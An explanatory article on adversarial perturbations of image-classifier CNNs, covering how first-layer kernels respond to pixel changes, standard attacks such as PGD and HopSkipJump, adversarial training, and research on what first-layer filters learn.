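# Adversarial perturbations of first-layer feature maps in naturally trained convolutional networks

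## What are feature maps, adversarial perturbations and natural training?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "frog". Many of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass the picture through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a stack of number grids and outputs another stack, called its feature maps. A change to the pixels can affect the rest of the network only through the first layer's feature maps, so that layer is an obvious place to look for the origin of the failure.

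### From pixels to feature maps

A colour image is an array of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). Images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each contains 3,072 numbers. Image files store each value as one of 256 brightness levels, so one level is a step of 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

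A convolutional layer slides small blocks of learned weights over this array. Each block is a kernel. A 3×3×3 kernel spans three rows, three columns and three colours, and therefore has 27 weights. At any one position the layer multiplies the 27 pixel values under the kernel by the 27 weights, adds the products, and adds one more learned number, the bias b:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₇x₂₇ + b

A kernel with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right, the same in all three colours, and a bias of zero is a crude detector of vertical edges. Over a patch of even brightness, the positive and negative terms cancel and y is 0. Over a patch with brightness 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, y is 9 × 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = 5.4. Mirroring the patch left to right changes y to −5.4.

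Sweeping the kernel across the image gives one value per position, a 32 by 32 grid if the layer pads the image's border with zeros. A layer has many kernels, and each produces one channel of the output. A feature map is the grid of values that a channel takes on a particular image, so it changes with every image, while the channel is a fixed part of the network. ResNet-20, a 20-layer network often used in work on this subject, has 16 kernels in its first layer, which contain 432 of the network's roughly 270,000 weights.

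Two operations usually follow the convolution. The first, batch normalisation, rescales each channel separately. It subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned offset β. During training, μ and σ are computed from the current batch of images. After training they are constants, so the operation multiplies the channel by γ/σ and shifts it. The second, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces every negative value with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Applied directly to the convolution's output, it would keep the edge detector's 5.4 and replace its −5.4 with zero.

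The ReLU is the only nonlinear step in this sequence. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, treat a convolutional layer without its activation function as a linear operator, that is, one large matrix with a constrained pattern of entries. If we ignore bias and offsets, doubling the input doubles the output, and the response to a sum of two images is the sum of the two responses.

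The next layer processes the first layer's output in the same way. In ResNet-20, a second-layer kernel covers a 3 by 3 window across all 16 channels, so it has 144 weights, and each of its outputs depends on a 5 by 5 patch of the original image. This patch widens with every layer. Layers near the input are called "early" or "shallow", and their outputs depend on small patches. "Late" or "deep" layers combine information from most or all of the image. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function can turn the logits into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order.

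### Adversarial examples and budgets

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier labels an image x correctly, an adversarial example is another valid image z, within a distance ε of x, for which a wrong class has the highest score. The budget ε is meaningful only for a specified distance measure.

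Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation by its l∞ or l2 distance. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the array. The usual l∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets an attacker change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to eight brightness levels. The l2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which an attacker can concentrate on one value or spread over all 3,072 at about 2.3 levels each. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the common l2 budget. Neither measure matches human vision exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede, but researchers keep using them because they are precise and because images within these budgets look almost unchanged.

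### How attackers find the perturbation

Most attacks run the training procedure's main tool in reverse. Training computes the gradient of a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, repeats one update:

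x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

Here ∇L holds one slope per pixel value. The attacker moves each value by a small fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its slope. The projection Π then brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit, and practical versions also keep the result between 0 and 1. The attacker repeats this for tens or hundreds of rounds, recomputing the slopes each time. The fast gradient sign method, which is older and weaker, takes a single step of size ε.

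Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that no gradient-based attack would do much better. Croce and Hein later showed that PGD's fixed step size limits it, because runs tend to level off below the highest attainable loss. Their Auto-PGD begins with a large step of 2ε and checks progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if a whole interval at an unchanged step size produced no new highest loss, it halves the step and restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. The gain is consistent but modest. Across 43 defended models, average robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under attack) was 54.00% with Auto-PGD and 54.84% with the best ordinary PGD setting, when both maximised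 the usual cross-entropy loss.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner turns the problem round. PGD fixes the budget and maximises the loss inside it, whereas their method looks for the smallest change that succeeds. In its l2 form it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the perturbation and f is positive as long as the attacker's target class trails some other class in the logits, and zero once it leads. A search over the constant c settles how much weight success should carry against size. The perturbation that results tends to sit just past the point where the label flips, while PGD typically goes on raising the loss well beyond it.

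Both methods need white-box access, meaning access to the network's weights and gradients. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an attack, HopSkipJump, that needs only the predicted label. The attacker starts with an image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original by binary search until it reaches the boundary where the label changes. The attacker then tries many small random shifts from that point and averages them, flipping the sign of those that lose the wrong label. This average estimates the gradient's direction. The attacker takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary by binary search, and repeats. Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, HopSkipJump is designed to find a small perturbation rather than to stay within a fixed perturbation budget.

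Attacks can show that a network is weak but cannot prove that it is robust. If PGD fails on an image, a better attack may still succeed. Some defences score well because of gradient masking, which makes the gradients uninformative and stalls the attack without making the network more stable. Croce and Hein therefore combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two other kinds of attack, one of which uses no gradients, into a fixed test called AutoAttack. When they ran it on more than 50 published defences, the robust accuracy of 13 was over ten percentage points lower than reported. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, now uses AutoAttack as its standard test.

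### Natural and adversarial training

Natural training minimises the average loss on clean images. A naturally trained network, in the strict sense, also has no defence of any other kind, either during training or in use. Adversarial training changes what the network trains on. Mądry and colleagues wrote the two objectives side by side, with θ for the network's weights, y for the correct label and S for the set of perturbations within the budget:

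natural: minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x, y)

adversarial: minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, adversarial training means attacking every batch of training images with a few steps of PGD and then updating the weights on the attacked images. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set on ResNet-18, a larger relative of ResNet-20. It took 3 seconds with natural training and 30 seconds with PGD adversarial training.

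Zhang and colleagues' naturally trained ResNet-18 classifies 94.85% of clean test images correctly and 0.0% under AutoAttack, while their adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifies 83.83% and 46.34% correctly. As of April 2026, the last row of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table at 8/255 is a naturally trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top row is an adversarially trained model with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, which used 300 million synthetic training images. Mądry and colleagues' original model has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy in the same table.

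Adversarial training works up to a point, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss by comparing RobustBench's models with naturally trained networks of the same or a closely related design. The 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 lose an average of 7.59 percentage points of clean accuracy and have a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the average loss at 4/255 is 8.52 points.

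Because attacks can only overstate robustness, a better attack could lower the 46% and the 74%, but the zeros are final. The zeros also have little to do with the size of the disturbance alone. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.03 per value, just under 8/255, the naturally trained ResNet-18 kept 97.64% of its correct predictions. Nearly all changes of that size are harmless to it, but an attacker can find a harmful one for practically every image.

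Training on clean data may not be the cause of adversarial examples. Daniely and Mehalel proved that CNNs with random, untrained weights have them too, and that a single gradient step finds them. Their l2 distance from the original image is proportional to the image's l2 norm divided by the square root of the number of input values, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem does not specify the constant of proportionality, and it covers smooth activation functions but not the ReLU, so it does not apply directly to the networks above. It still makes it harder to attribute adversarial examples entirely to training.

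The networks used to study first-layer perturbations are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) naturally trained a ResNet-20 to 92.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and then attacked the images it classified correctly. Auto-PGD at 8/255 left 0.00% of them correctly classified, Carlini and Wagner's attack left 0.37%, and HopSkipJump left 1.86%.

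All these scores describe a network as a whole. Coppola and Lee looked at the first layer and found that corrupting three particular channels out of 16 was enough to cut accuracy by 98%. The other thirteen feature maps were the same as for the clean image, yet the nineteen layers that followed still produced the wrong answer. This is surprising because the first layer is only a bank of 16 linear filters. Each output is a weighted sum of 27 pixel values, so changing each value by at most 8/255 can shift the sum only by a limited amount, which can be calculated from the weights.

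## What do the first layer's channels encode?

How much a small pixel change can alter a channel's output depends on the weights in that channel's kernel. First-layer kernels are the easiest weights in a CNN to inspect. They act directly on red, green and blue values, so they can be displayed as small colour images, which look much the same across networks.

### Edges, colours and spare kernels

Ordinary training produces two main families of first-layer kernel. One consists of detectors for edges and stripes at various angles, which researchers call Gabor-like filters ("filter" is another word for kernel). As *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) notes, first layers learn them across many settings. A Gabor function is a wave that fades out in every direction from its centre:

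g(x, y) = A · exp(−(x² + y²)/2) · cos(2πfx + φ)

x and y are distances from the centre, A sets the strength, f sets how closely the stripes are packed, and φ slides them sideways under the bell-shaped envelope. Shifting, rotating and stretching this pattern gives the rest of the family. When φ is zero, a positive stripe runs through the centre between two negative ones, and the kernel responds to thin lines. When φ is a quarter turn, one half is positive and the other negative, and the kernel responds to edges. The kernel in the previous section, with columns of −1, 0 and +1, is roughly the smallest possible edge kernel of this kind.

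Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, measured how closely first-layer kernels resemble Gabor functions. They trained a network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with 64 first-layer kernels of 7 by 7 weights, fitted a Gabor function to each kernel, and kept the 48 best matches. The average correlation between those kernels and their fits was 92.6%. This is higher than the average for all 64 would be, since some of the other 16 had more complex shapes that neither a Gabor function nor a simple blob describes. The 48 covered the range of orientations fairly evenly, and most had closely packed stripes suited to thin boundaries. The network also had an unusual extra layer with a single kernel in front of these 64. When they removed it, round blobs appeared among the oriented kernels.

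Edge detectors tend to come in pairs with opposite signs. A kernel responds negatively to the mirror image of the edge it detects. The ReLU sets that response to zero, so the network needs a second kernel with the signs reversed to detect the mirrored edge.

The other family compares colours. For example, a 3×3×3 kernel might have +1 in all nine red positions, −1 in all nine green ones and 0 for blue. On a grey patch, red equals green, so the output is zero at any brightness. On a patch with red at 0.8 and green at 0.3, the output is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. Many learned kernels combine the two and respond to an edge between two particular colours.

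Some kernels contribute very little. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) analysed the 3 by 3 grids of weights in a large collection of public models. A first-layer kernel contains three such grids, one per colour. Networks with more weights than their task required had many grids that were near copies of one another or close to zero, meaning that their largest weight was at most a hundredth of the largest weight in the layer. This finding covers whole networks, so it does not give the share of spare kernels in a typical first layer, but it suggests that 16 channels may not carry 16 different pieces of information.

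### Measuring the layer as a whole

Pictures of first-layer kernels show that different networks' kernels look similar, but not how similar they are. Comparing kernels one by one does not work well either, because two networks may learn the same kernels in a different order, or different mixtures of them that carry the same information. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, avoided this problem by measuring how sensitive the layer as a whole is to different patterns.

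The analysis starts with the images, not the network. Every 3 by 3 patch of a colour image is a list of 27 numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) of a large set of patches finds 27 mutually perpendicular patterns, u₁ to u₂₇, in decreasing order of how much the patches vary along each. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike, so patches vary most in overall brightness and least in fine alternations from one pixel to the next. Each pattern covers a narrow band of spatial frequency (how quickly the values alternate across the image), from low frequencies in the first patterns to high frequencies in the last.

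The energy profile of a first layer with K kernels w₁ to w_K is the list of 27 numbers eᵢ given by

eᵢ² = (1/K) · Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

The product wₖ · uᵢ is the output of kernel k, before any bias, when its input patch equals pattern i. Squaring removes the sign, and the sum averages over the kernels, so eᵢ is the layer's typical response to one unit of pattern i.

Chowers and Weiss compared profiles by their correlation, which is 1 when two profiles have the same shape, whatever their overall size. Most of their networks were copies of VGG11, an 11-layer CNN, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) or CelebA (photographs of celebrity faces).

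| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random starting points | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer kernels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Trained and untrained | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Random labels and untrained | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

An untrained layer has a nearly flat profile, since random weights are not tuned to any particular pattern. A trained layer responds weakly to the lowest and highest frequencies and most strongly to those in between. Chowers and Weiss found the same kind of profile in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

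The energy profile describes what the first layer as a whole amplifies, so it cannot pick out individual channels such as the three that broke Coppola and Lee's network. Reordering the kernels leaves the profile unchanged, and so does replacing them with rotated mixtures of one another. Two first layers with identical profiles can therefore contain quite different kernels.

### Is the hump there because it helps?

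The first layer's peak at intermediate frequencies seems to contribute little to object recognition in deep VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. It could be expected to help, because very low frequencies mostly follow the lighting, very high ones contain a lot of noise, and human vision is also most sensitive in between. Chowers and Weiss tested whether it does by freezing the first layer's kernels at their random starting values and training only the later layers. This made almost no difference to the loss or accuracy on either training or held-out images. The difference was larger in shallower networks and shrank as depth increased.

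VGG's first layer has 64 kernels, and 64 random weighted sums of a patch are more than enough to determine its 27 values. A random first layer therefore loses no information before the ReLU, and the second layer can learn whatever combinations it needs. The experiment shows only that later layers can make up for the absence of the learned profile when the images are clean, not that the profile is useless.

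For the random-label results in the table, Chowers and Weiss gave each training image a random label, so the network could only memorise. No set of features is the right one for random labels, yet the first layer developed nearly the same profile as with true labels, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. The hump must therefore come from something that both kinds of training share, either the images or the training procedure.

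### A formula for the profile

Chowers and Weiss analysed a network simple enough to solve by hand. It has one convolutional layer and no ReLU, and its output is the layer's response averaged over all positions. Training minimises the squared error by gradient descent, starting from small random kernels.

The output is an average over positions, so it depends on the image only through the average patch, and every kernel receives the same gradient. After t steps, each kernel is therefore its own random initialization plus one pattern shared by all kernels.

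Along each principal component, this common pattern grows independently of the others. Call its strength along component i by the letter a, and let λᵢ² be the variance of the training patches along that component. Leaving out constant factors, each step of gradient descent is

a ← a − η(λᵢ²a − bᵢ)

where η is the learning rate and bᵢ measures how the component varies together with the labels in the training set. Repeating this from a = 0 gives a geometric series, which adds up to

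a = (bᵢ/λᵢ²) · [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ]

The last step concerns bᵢ. Chowers and Weiss assume that labels are uncorrelated with individual components, so that knowing how much of pattern i a patch contains does not help to guess whether the picture shows a ship or a frog. In an infinite training set bᵢ would be zero. In a finite one a small accidental correlation remains, and its typical size is proportional to λᵢ, because components that vary more produce larger accidents. Substituting this into the sum, and collecting all constants in c, gives

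eᵢ = c · |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / λᵢ + ξᵢ

where ξᵢ is what remains of the random start and vanishes as the starting weights get smaller. The labels have dropped out. Only the statistics of the patches, the learning rate and the number of steps are left, which is why true and random labels should give the same profile. In this model the first layer is fitting coincidences, and their sizes follow from the images.

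Early in training, the bracket is approximately ηtλᵢ², so eᵢ is proportional to λᵢ and the layer responds most to the patterns that are strongest in photographs. If the learning rate is small enough, the term (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ shrinks to zero as t grows, and eᵢ settles at c/λᵢ, first for the components with a large variance. In the limit, every component's response eᵢ is inversely proportional to its standard deviation λᵢ, and its energy eᵢ² to its variance λᵢ².

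A layer with this property whitens its input, a term taken from white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies. If one component has a tenth of another's standard deviation and the layer responds to it ten times as strongly, the two are equally strong in the output. Real training stops long before the limit, so whitening is only partial. The following values come from the formula with c = 1, ηt = 100 and a small learning rate.

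| Standard deviation λ of the component in the images | Response e at this stage | Response e in the limit | Strength in the output at this stage (e × λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 0.03 | 2.9 | 33 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 100 | 0.01 |

The second column shows the same hump as real networks do. Training has already equalised the two strongest components and has barely begun on the weakest. The peak lies where ηtλ² is about 1.3, so it moves towards finer patterns as training goes on. Older theories of vision hold that a system should whiten only components well above the noise. Here a similar cut-off appears only because training ends.

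### Does it hold for real networks?

The theory is for a one-layer linear network, which is much simpler than a ResNet, so Chowers and Weiss checked it in several ways. In CIFAR-10 and in ten ImageNet classes, the correlation between each class and each component was close to zero, as the theory assumes. The formula's profile correlated with the measured one at 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA and an average of 0.90 across five ImageNet models, compared with about 0.1 for untrained layers. However, they chose the best-fitting value of t, which gave the formula one free parameter to match each curve.

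The effect of whitening can also be seen without any fitting. In a photograph, the colour values of two pixels ten positions apart have a correlation above 0.5. A layer of random kernels barely changes this correlation. In the output of a trained first layer, the correlation at that distance is around 0.2, and perfect whitening would bring it to zero.

The most convincing tests are two interventions. In the first, Chowers and Weiss sorted the CIFAR-10 images into ten new classes according to how much of a single component they contained. This broke the assumption about labels, and the profiles for true and random labels, which had been nearly identical, became uncorrelated. So the task can shape the first layer when a single component reveals the class, but it does not do so in ordinary photographs. In the second, they kept the labels and multiplied one component by a constant factor in every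 patch. The learned profile changed as the formula predicted.

The theory explains the profile but not the variety of kernels. In the linear model every kernel learns the same pattern, whereas a real first layer contains dozens of different edges and colour contrasts. The ReLU and the later layers presumably account for this variety.

The boost is the important part for robustness. Natural training makes the first layer respond disproportionately strongly to patterns that are faint in photographs, and an attacker can add exactly those patterns. Chowers and Weiss detected no benefit to clean accuracy from this boost in deep networks, so a different training objective might well produce a different layer.

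### What adversarial training does to digits

Mądry and colleagues examined the first layers of two networks adversarially trained on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. Each first layer had 32 kernels, but the network used only three of them, each with a single nonzero weight.

A kernel with one weight cannot detect an edge, because it looks at one pixel. Together with the bias and the ReLU it computes

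ReLU(αx − β)

for constants α and β, where x is the brightness of that pixel. This is a thresholding filter: with both constants positive, its output is zero for every pixel darker than β/α and rises in a straight line above that. The usual l∞ budget on MNIST is 0.3, far larger than on CIFAR-10. Suppose the threshold is at 0.5. An attacker can raise a black background pixel from 0 to 0.3, and the output is still exactly zero, so the change never reaches the second layer. A white pixel has no such protection. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 cuts the filter's output from 0.5α to 0.2α.

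The first layer of an adversarially trained MNIST network passes on three copies of the digit, each thresholded at a different brightness. This loses little information because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white. Adversarial training alone produced this thresholding, but building it into a network by hand, without such training, gave no protection.

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks of the same design against l∞, l2 and l1 attacks, where the l1 distance is the sum of all the absolute changes. Many kernels with one non-zero weight appeared in the l∞ model, but none appeared in the l2 or l1 models, so these kernels are a response to the l∞ limit rather than a general feature of robust networks. An l∞ attacker may change every pixel but none by much, and a threshold stops many small changes.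 An l2 or l1 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels and push them over the threshold.

A threshold can also cause gradient masking. Below the threshold, the filter's output is flat, so the gradient with respect to that pixel is zero and does not show PGD that a larger change would have an effect. With an l2 budget of 2.0, the l∞ model of Maini and colleagues had 68.8% accuracy under PGD but 18.2% under the Boundary Attack, which, like HopSkipJump, needs only the predicted labels. Their l2 model was instead less accurate under PGD (69.2%) than under the Boundary Attack (81.4%). The l∞ model's gap was wider for l1 perturbations, with 61.8% accuracy under PGD and 5.3% under a gradient-free attack.

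The l∞ model was not trained for those budgets, so the low scores do not refute its 90.3% accuracy under l∞ attacks. But all the l∞ attacks in that test used gradients, which leaves some doubt about the 90.3%. Maini and colleagues are cautious about naming thresholding filters as the cause. These filters and weakness to gradient-free attacks often occurred together, but the number of filters did not predict the amount of masking, and a model with more of them sometimes held up better.

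### From digits to photographs

Photographs have many middle tones, so a layer that thresholds the image at three brightness levels would discard much of the information in them. Adversarial training still changes the first layer of models trained on photographs in a related way. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, collected 71 robust models from RobustBench's l∞ leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The models had 13 architectures and contained about 616 million 3 by 3 grids of weights. For each architecture, they also obtained a model without any defence. They trained these models themselves for the two CIFAR datasets and downloaded them for ImageNet.

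They then compared the shapes of the grids. They discarded those close to zero, scaled the rest to the same maximum, and described each as a mixture of nine basic patterns. To measure how far the mixtures in robust models differed from those in normal ones, they used a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Over whole networks, it was 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for ImageNet.

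The differences were small through most of the network and large near the end, and the first layer stood out sharply from the layers just after it. When Gavrikov and Keuper pooled the first layer with the second, the outlier disappeared. They took this as a sign that the change is confined to the first layer, but the second layer usually has many more grids than the first and would dominate the pool.

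The normal first layers had the usual variety of kernels. In almost all the robust ones, many kernels were weighted sums of the three colours at a single pixel, with hardly any weight on the neighbours. Each of these kernels outputs a colour-weighted brightness. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that, together with the ReLU, such a kernel works as a threshold, like the one-weight kernels on MNIST. To check, they took a few of these kernels from one robust network and subtracted their feature maps for a clean image from those for the same image under attack. The difference was blank across whole regions, covering the cat in one map and the background in another. This fits their hypothesis, but it is a visual check on a handful of channels, and they did not measure how much of the network's robustness depends on the thresholding.

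Adversarial training simplified the first layer, but across the whole network the robust models had more varied kernels than the normal ones, and fewer that were close to zero. The difference in variety was clearest in the deepest layers, where many of the normal models' kernels resemble plain blurs. Because adversarial training produced both changes at once, comparing finished networks cannot show which one matters more.

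It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond small images. The contrast between robust and normal models shrinks as the dataset becomes more complex, and Gavrikov and Keuper offer several possible reasons. The ImageNet models were smaller, averaging 2 million 3 by 3 grids against 9 million for the CIFAR models, so they had fewer spare weights for adversarial training to use. They were also less robust and were trained with a different perturbation budget. Most importantly, the ImageNet figure excludes the first layer, because the study covered only 3 by 3 grids and the first-layer kernels in those networks are larger. Gavrikov and Keuper expected a similar pattern there but did not test it.

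Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, had already looked at such first layers in networks trained against l2 rather than l∞ attacks. They compared naturally and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. AlexNet's 64 first-layer kernels have 11 by 11 weights per colour, so their shapes are easy to see. After adversarial training they were still recognisable edge detectors, but they were smoother and less varied, and many had changed from colour to black and white. Chen and colleagues report no thresholding filters, which agrees with what Maini and colleagues found for l2 training on digits.

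Chen and colleagues measured smoothness using total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. Averaged over a network's convolutional layers, it fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly, from 18 to 20, in ResNet-50, the most modern of the three designs.

A smooth kernel averages over its neighbourhood, so rapid alternations between pixels largely cancel. Chen and colleagues added mild random noise to ImageNet images and measured the roughness of AlexNet's first-layer feature maps before and after. The maps became rougher in the naturally trained network but hardly changed in the adversarially trained one, even though that network had never trained on random noise. This test used random noise, whereas an attacker who knows the kernels can choose a perturbation that does not cancel.

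Adversarial training has a similar effect on much smaller kernels. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) compared ResNets with 16 first-layer kernels of 3 by 3 weights per colour, the same number and size as in Coppola and Lee's network. Neighbouring weights tended to be more alike in the adversarially trained ResNet than in the naturally trained one. This smoothness alone does not explain the robustness of adversarially trained networks. Blurring the naturally trained ResNet's kernels, with no further training, raised its accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.03 only from 0.3% to 8.6%, compared with 40.3% for the adversarially trained ResNet. It also lowered clean accuracy from 85.6% to 63.1%.

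## How does perturbing feature maps differ from perturbing pixels?

A pixel-level perturbation changes the image. A feature-level perturbation changes a layer's feature maps, either through the pixels or by directly altering values inside the network. The two are easiest to compare at the first layer, where the convolution is linear, so its weights determine exactly how far a given pixel change moves each channel. Although every pixel change produces a definite feature change, most feature changes could not come from any image.

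"Feature-level" also has an unrelated meaning in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021), where it refers to visible changes that a person can describe, made with an image generator. One such attack, designed to make a ResNet-50 mistake bees for flies, consisted of coloured circles. Pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee then moved the network from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". The feature here is an object or texture in the picture, and the attack does not directly alter the classifier's feature maps.

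### How far a pixel change can move a channel

If an attacker adds d₁ to d₂₇ to the 27 pixel values under a 3×3×3 kernel with weights w₁ to w₂₇, the output at that position shifts by

Δy = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₂₇d₂₇

Perturbing the pixels shifts a first-layer feature map, before the activation function, by the convolution of the kernel with the perturbation. For a given perturbation, this shift is the same for every image, because the original pixel values and the bias cancel when the clean feature map is subtracted from the perturbed one.

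Under an l∞ budget ε, each dᵢ lies between −ε and ε. The sum is largest when every dᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as its weight, because all 27 products are then positive:

largest shift = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₂₇|) = ε‖w‖₁

The sum of absolute weights is the kernel's l1 norm. Under an l2 budget, the best perturbation is proportional to the kernel itself, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

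largest shift = ε · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₂₇²) = ε‖w‖₂

Suppose all 27 weights are either 0.2 or −0.2. Their l1 norm is 5.4, so with ε = 8/255 an attacker can shift the output by up to 5.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.169. If each dᵢ is instead random and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, its standard deviation is ε/√3, and the resulting shift in the output has a standard deviation of (ε/√3) · ‖w‖₂ = 0.0181 × 1.04 ≈ 0.019. The attacker's maximum shift is nine times this standard deviation because random changes mostly cancel, while the attacker's changes all shift the output in the same direction.

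For n weights of equal size, this ratio is √(3n), so it grows with the size of the kernel. AlexNet's first-layer kernels have 11 by 11 weights for each of three colours, or 363 in total, which gives a ratio of 33. This partly explains why a naturally trained network can withstand random noise at a budget that lets an attacker defeat it completely.

The shift is still small compared with a strong signal. The edge detector with columns of −1, 0 and +1 has an l1 norm of 18, so an attacker with the same budget can move its output by 0.565. An edge between brightness 0.2 and 0.8 produces an output of 5.4, about ten times as much. But on a patch of even brightness, the clean output is zero, and the attacker can raise it to the value that a real edge with a contrast of 16 brightness levels would produce.

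An l2 attacker can shift the output at a single position more than an l∞ attacker can. With a budget of 0.5, the example kernel's output can shift by 0.5 × 1.04 = 0.52, three times the l∞ figure. This uses the whole budget on the 27 values under the kernel, moving each by about 25 brightness levels, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. If the attacker spreads the budget evenly over all 3,072 values, the largest shift at any position is 0.049.

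Concentrating a kernel's weight on one pixel without changing its l2 norm reduces how far the l∞ attacker can shift its output, but not how far the l2 attacker can. A kernel with a single weight of 1.04 has the same l2 norm as the example kernel, but its l1 norm is 1.04 instead of 5.4, so the l∞ attacker can shift its output by only 0.033. This is consistent with the digit classifiers of Mądry and colleagues and of Maini and colleagues, where one-weight kernels appeared after l∞ training but not after l2 training.

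These limits apply to one channel at one position, and an attacker usually cannot reach all of them at once. A pixel already at black cannot become darker, and neighbouring positions share pixels. For the crude edge detector, a pixel that has a positive weight at one position has a negative weight at the position two columns to the right. Vertical stripes two pixels wide, alternately eight levels darker and eight levels brighter, shift every output except those near the border by the full 0.565, but half of these outputs rise and half fall, and no pattern can raise all of them by that amount.

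The channels also depend on the same pixels. Darkening the left column of a patch and brightening the right column has the greatest effect on the vertical edge detector and none on the horizontal one. A pixel perturbation is therefore a compromise between its effects on 16 channels at 1,024 positions.

Batch normalisation then multiplies each shift by the channel's factor γ/σ, so two channels with identical kernels can pass on changes of different sizes. The ReLU either passes the shift on unchanged, reduces it, or removes it where the normalised value is negative both before and after the change.

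### Feature states that no image can produce

A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, while a first layer with 16 channels outputs 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384. The layer is linear before its activation, so changing the pixels can move its output in at most 3,072 independent directions, leaving more than 13,000 out of reach. If someone added random numbers to the feature maps, on average less than 19% of the squared size of that change would lie in directions that pixels can produce. The ReLU changes the shape of the set of reachable states but cannot give it more dimensions. The valid pixel range and the limit on perturbation size restrict the set further, to a small region around the clean state.

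Edge detectors with opposite signs illustrate the difference. If one kernel is the exact negative of another, any pixel change that raises the first channel by 0.169 before the ReLU lowers the second by 0.169 at the same position. No pixel change can therefore raise both there, but someone with access to the feature maps could do so by changing two numbers.

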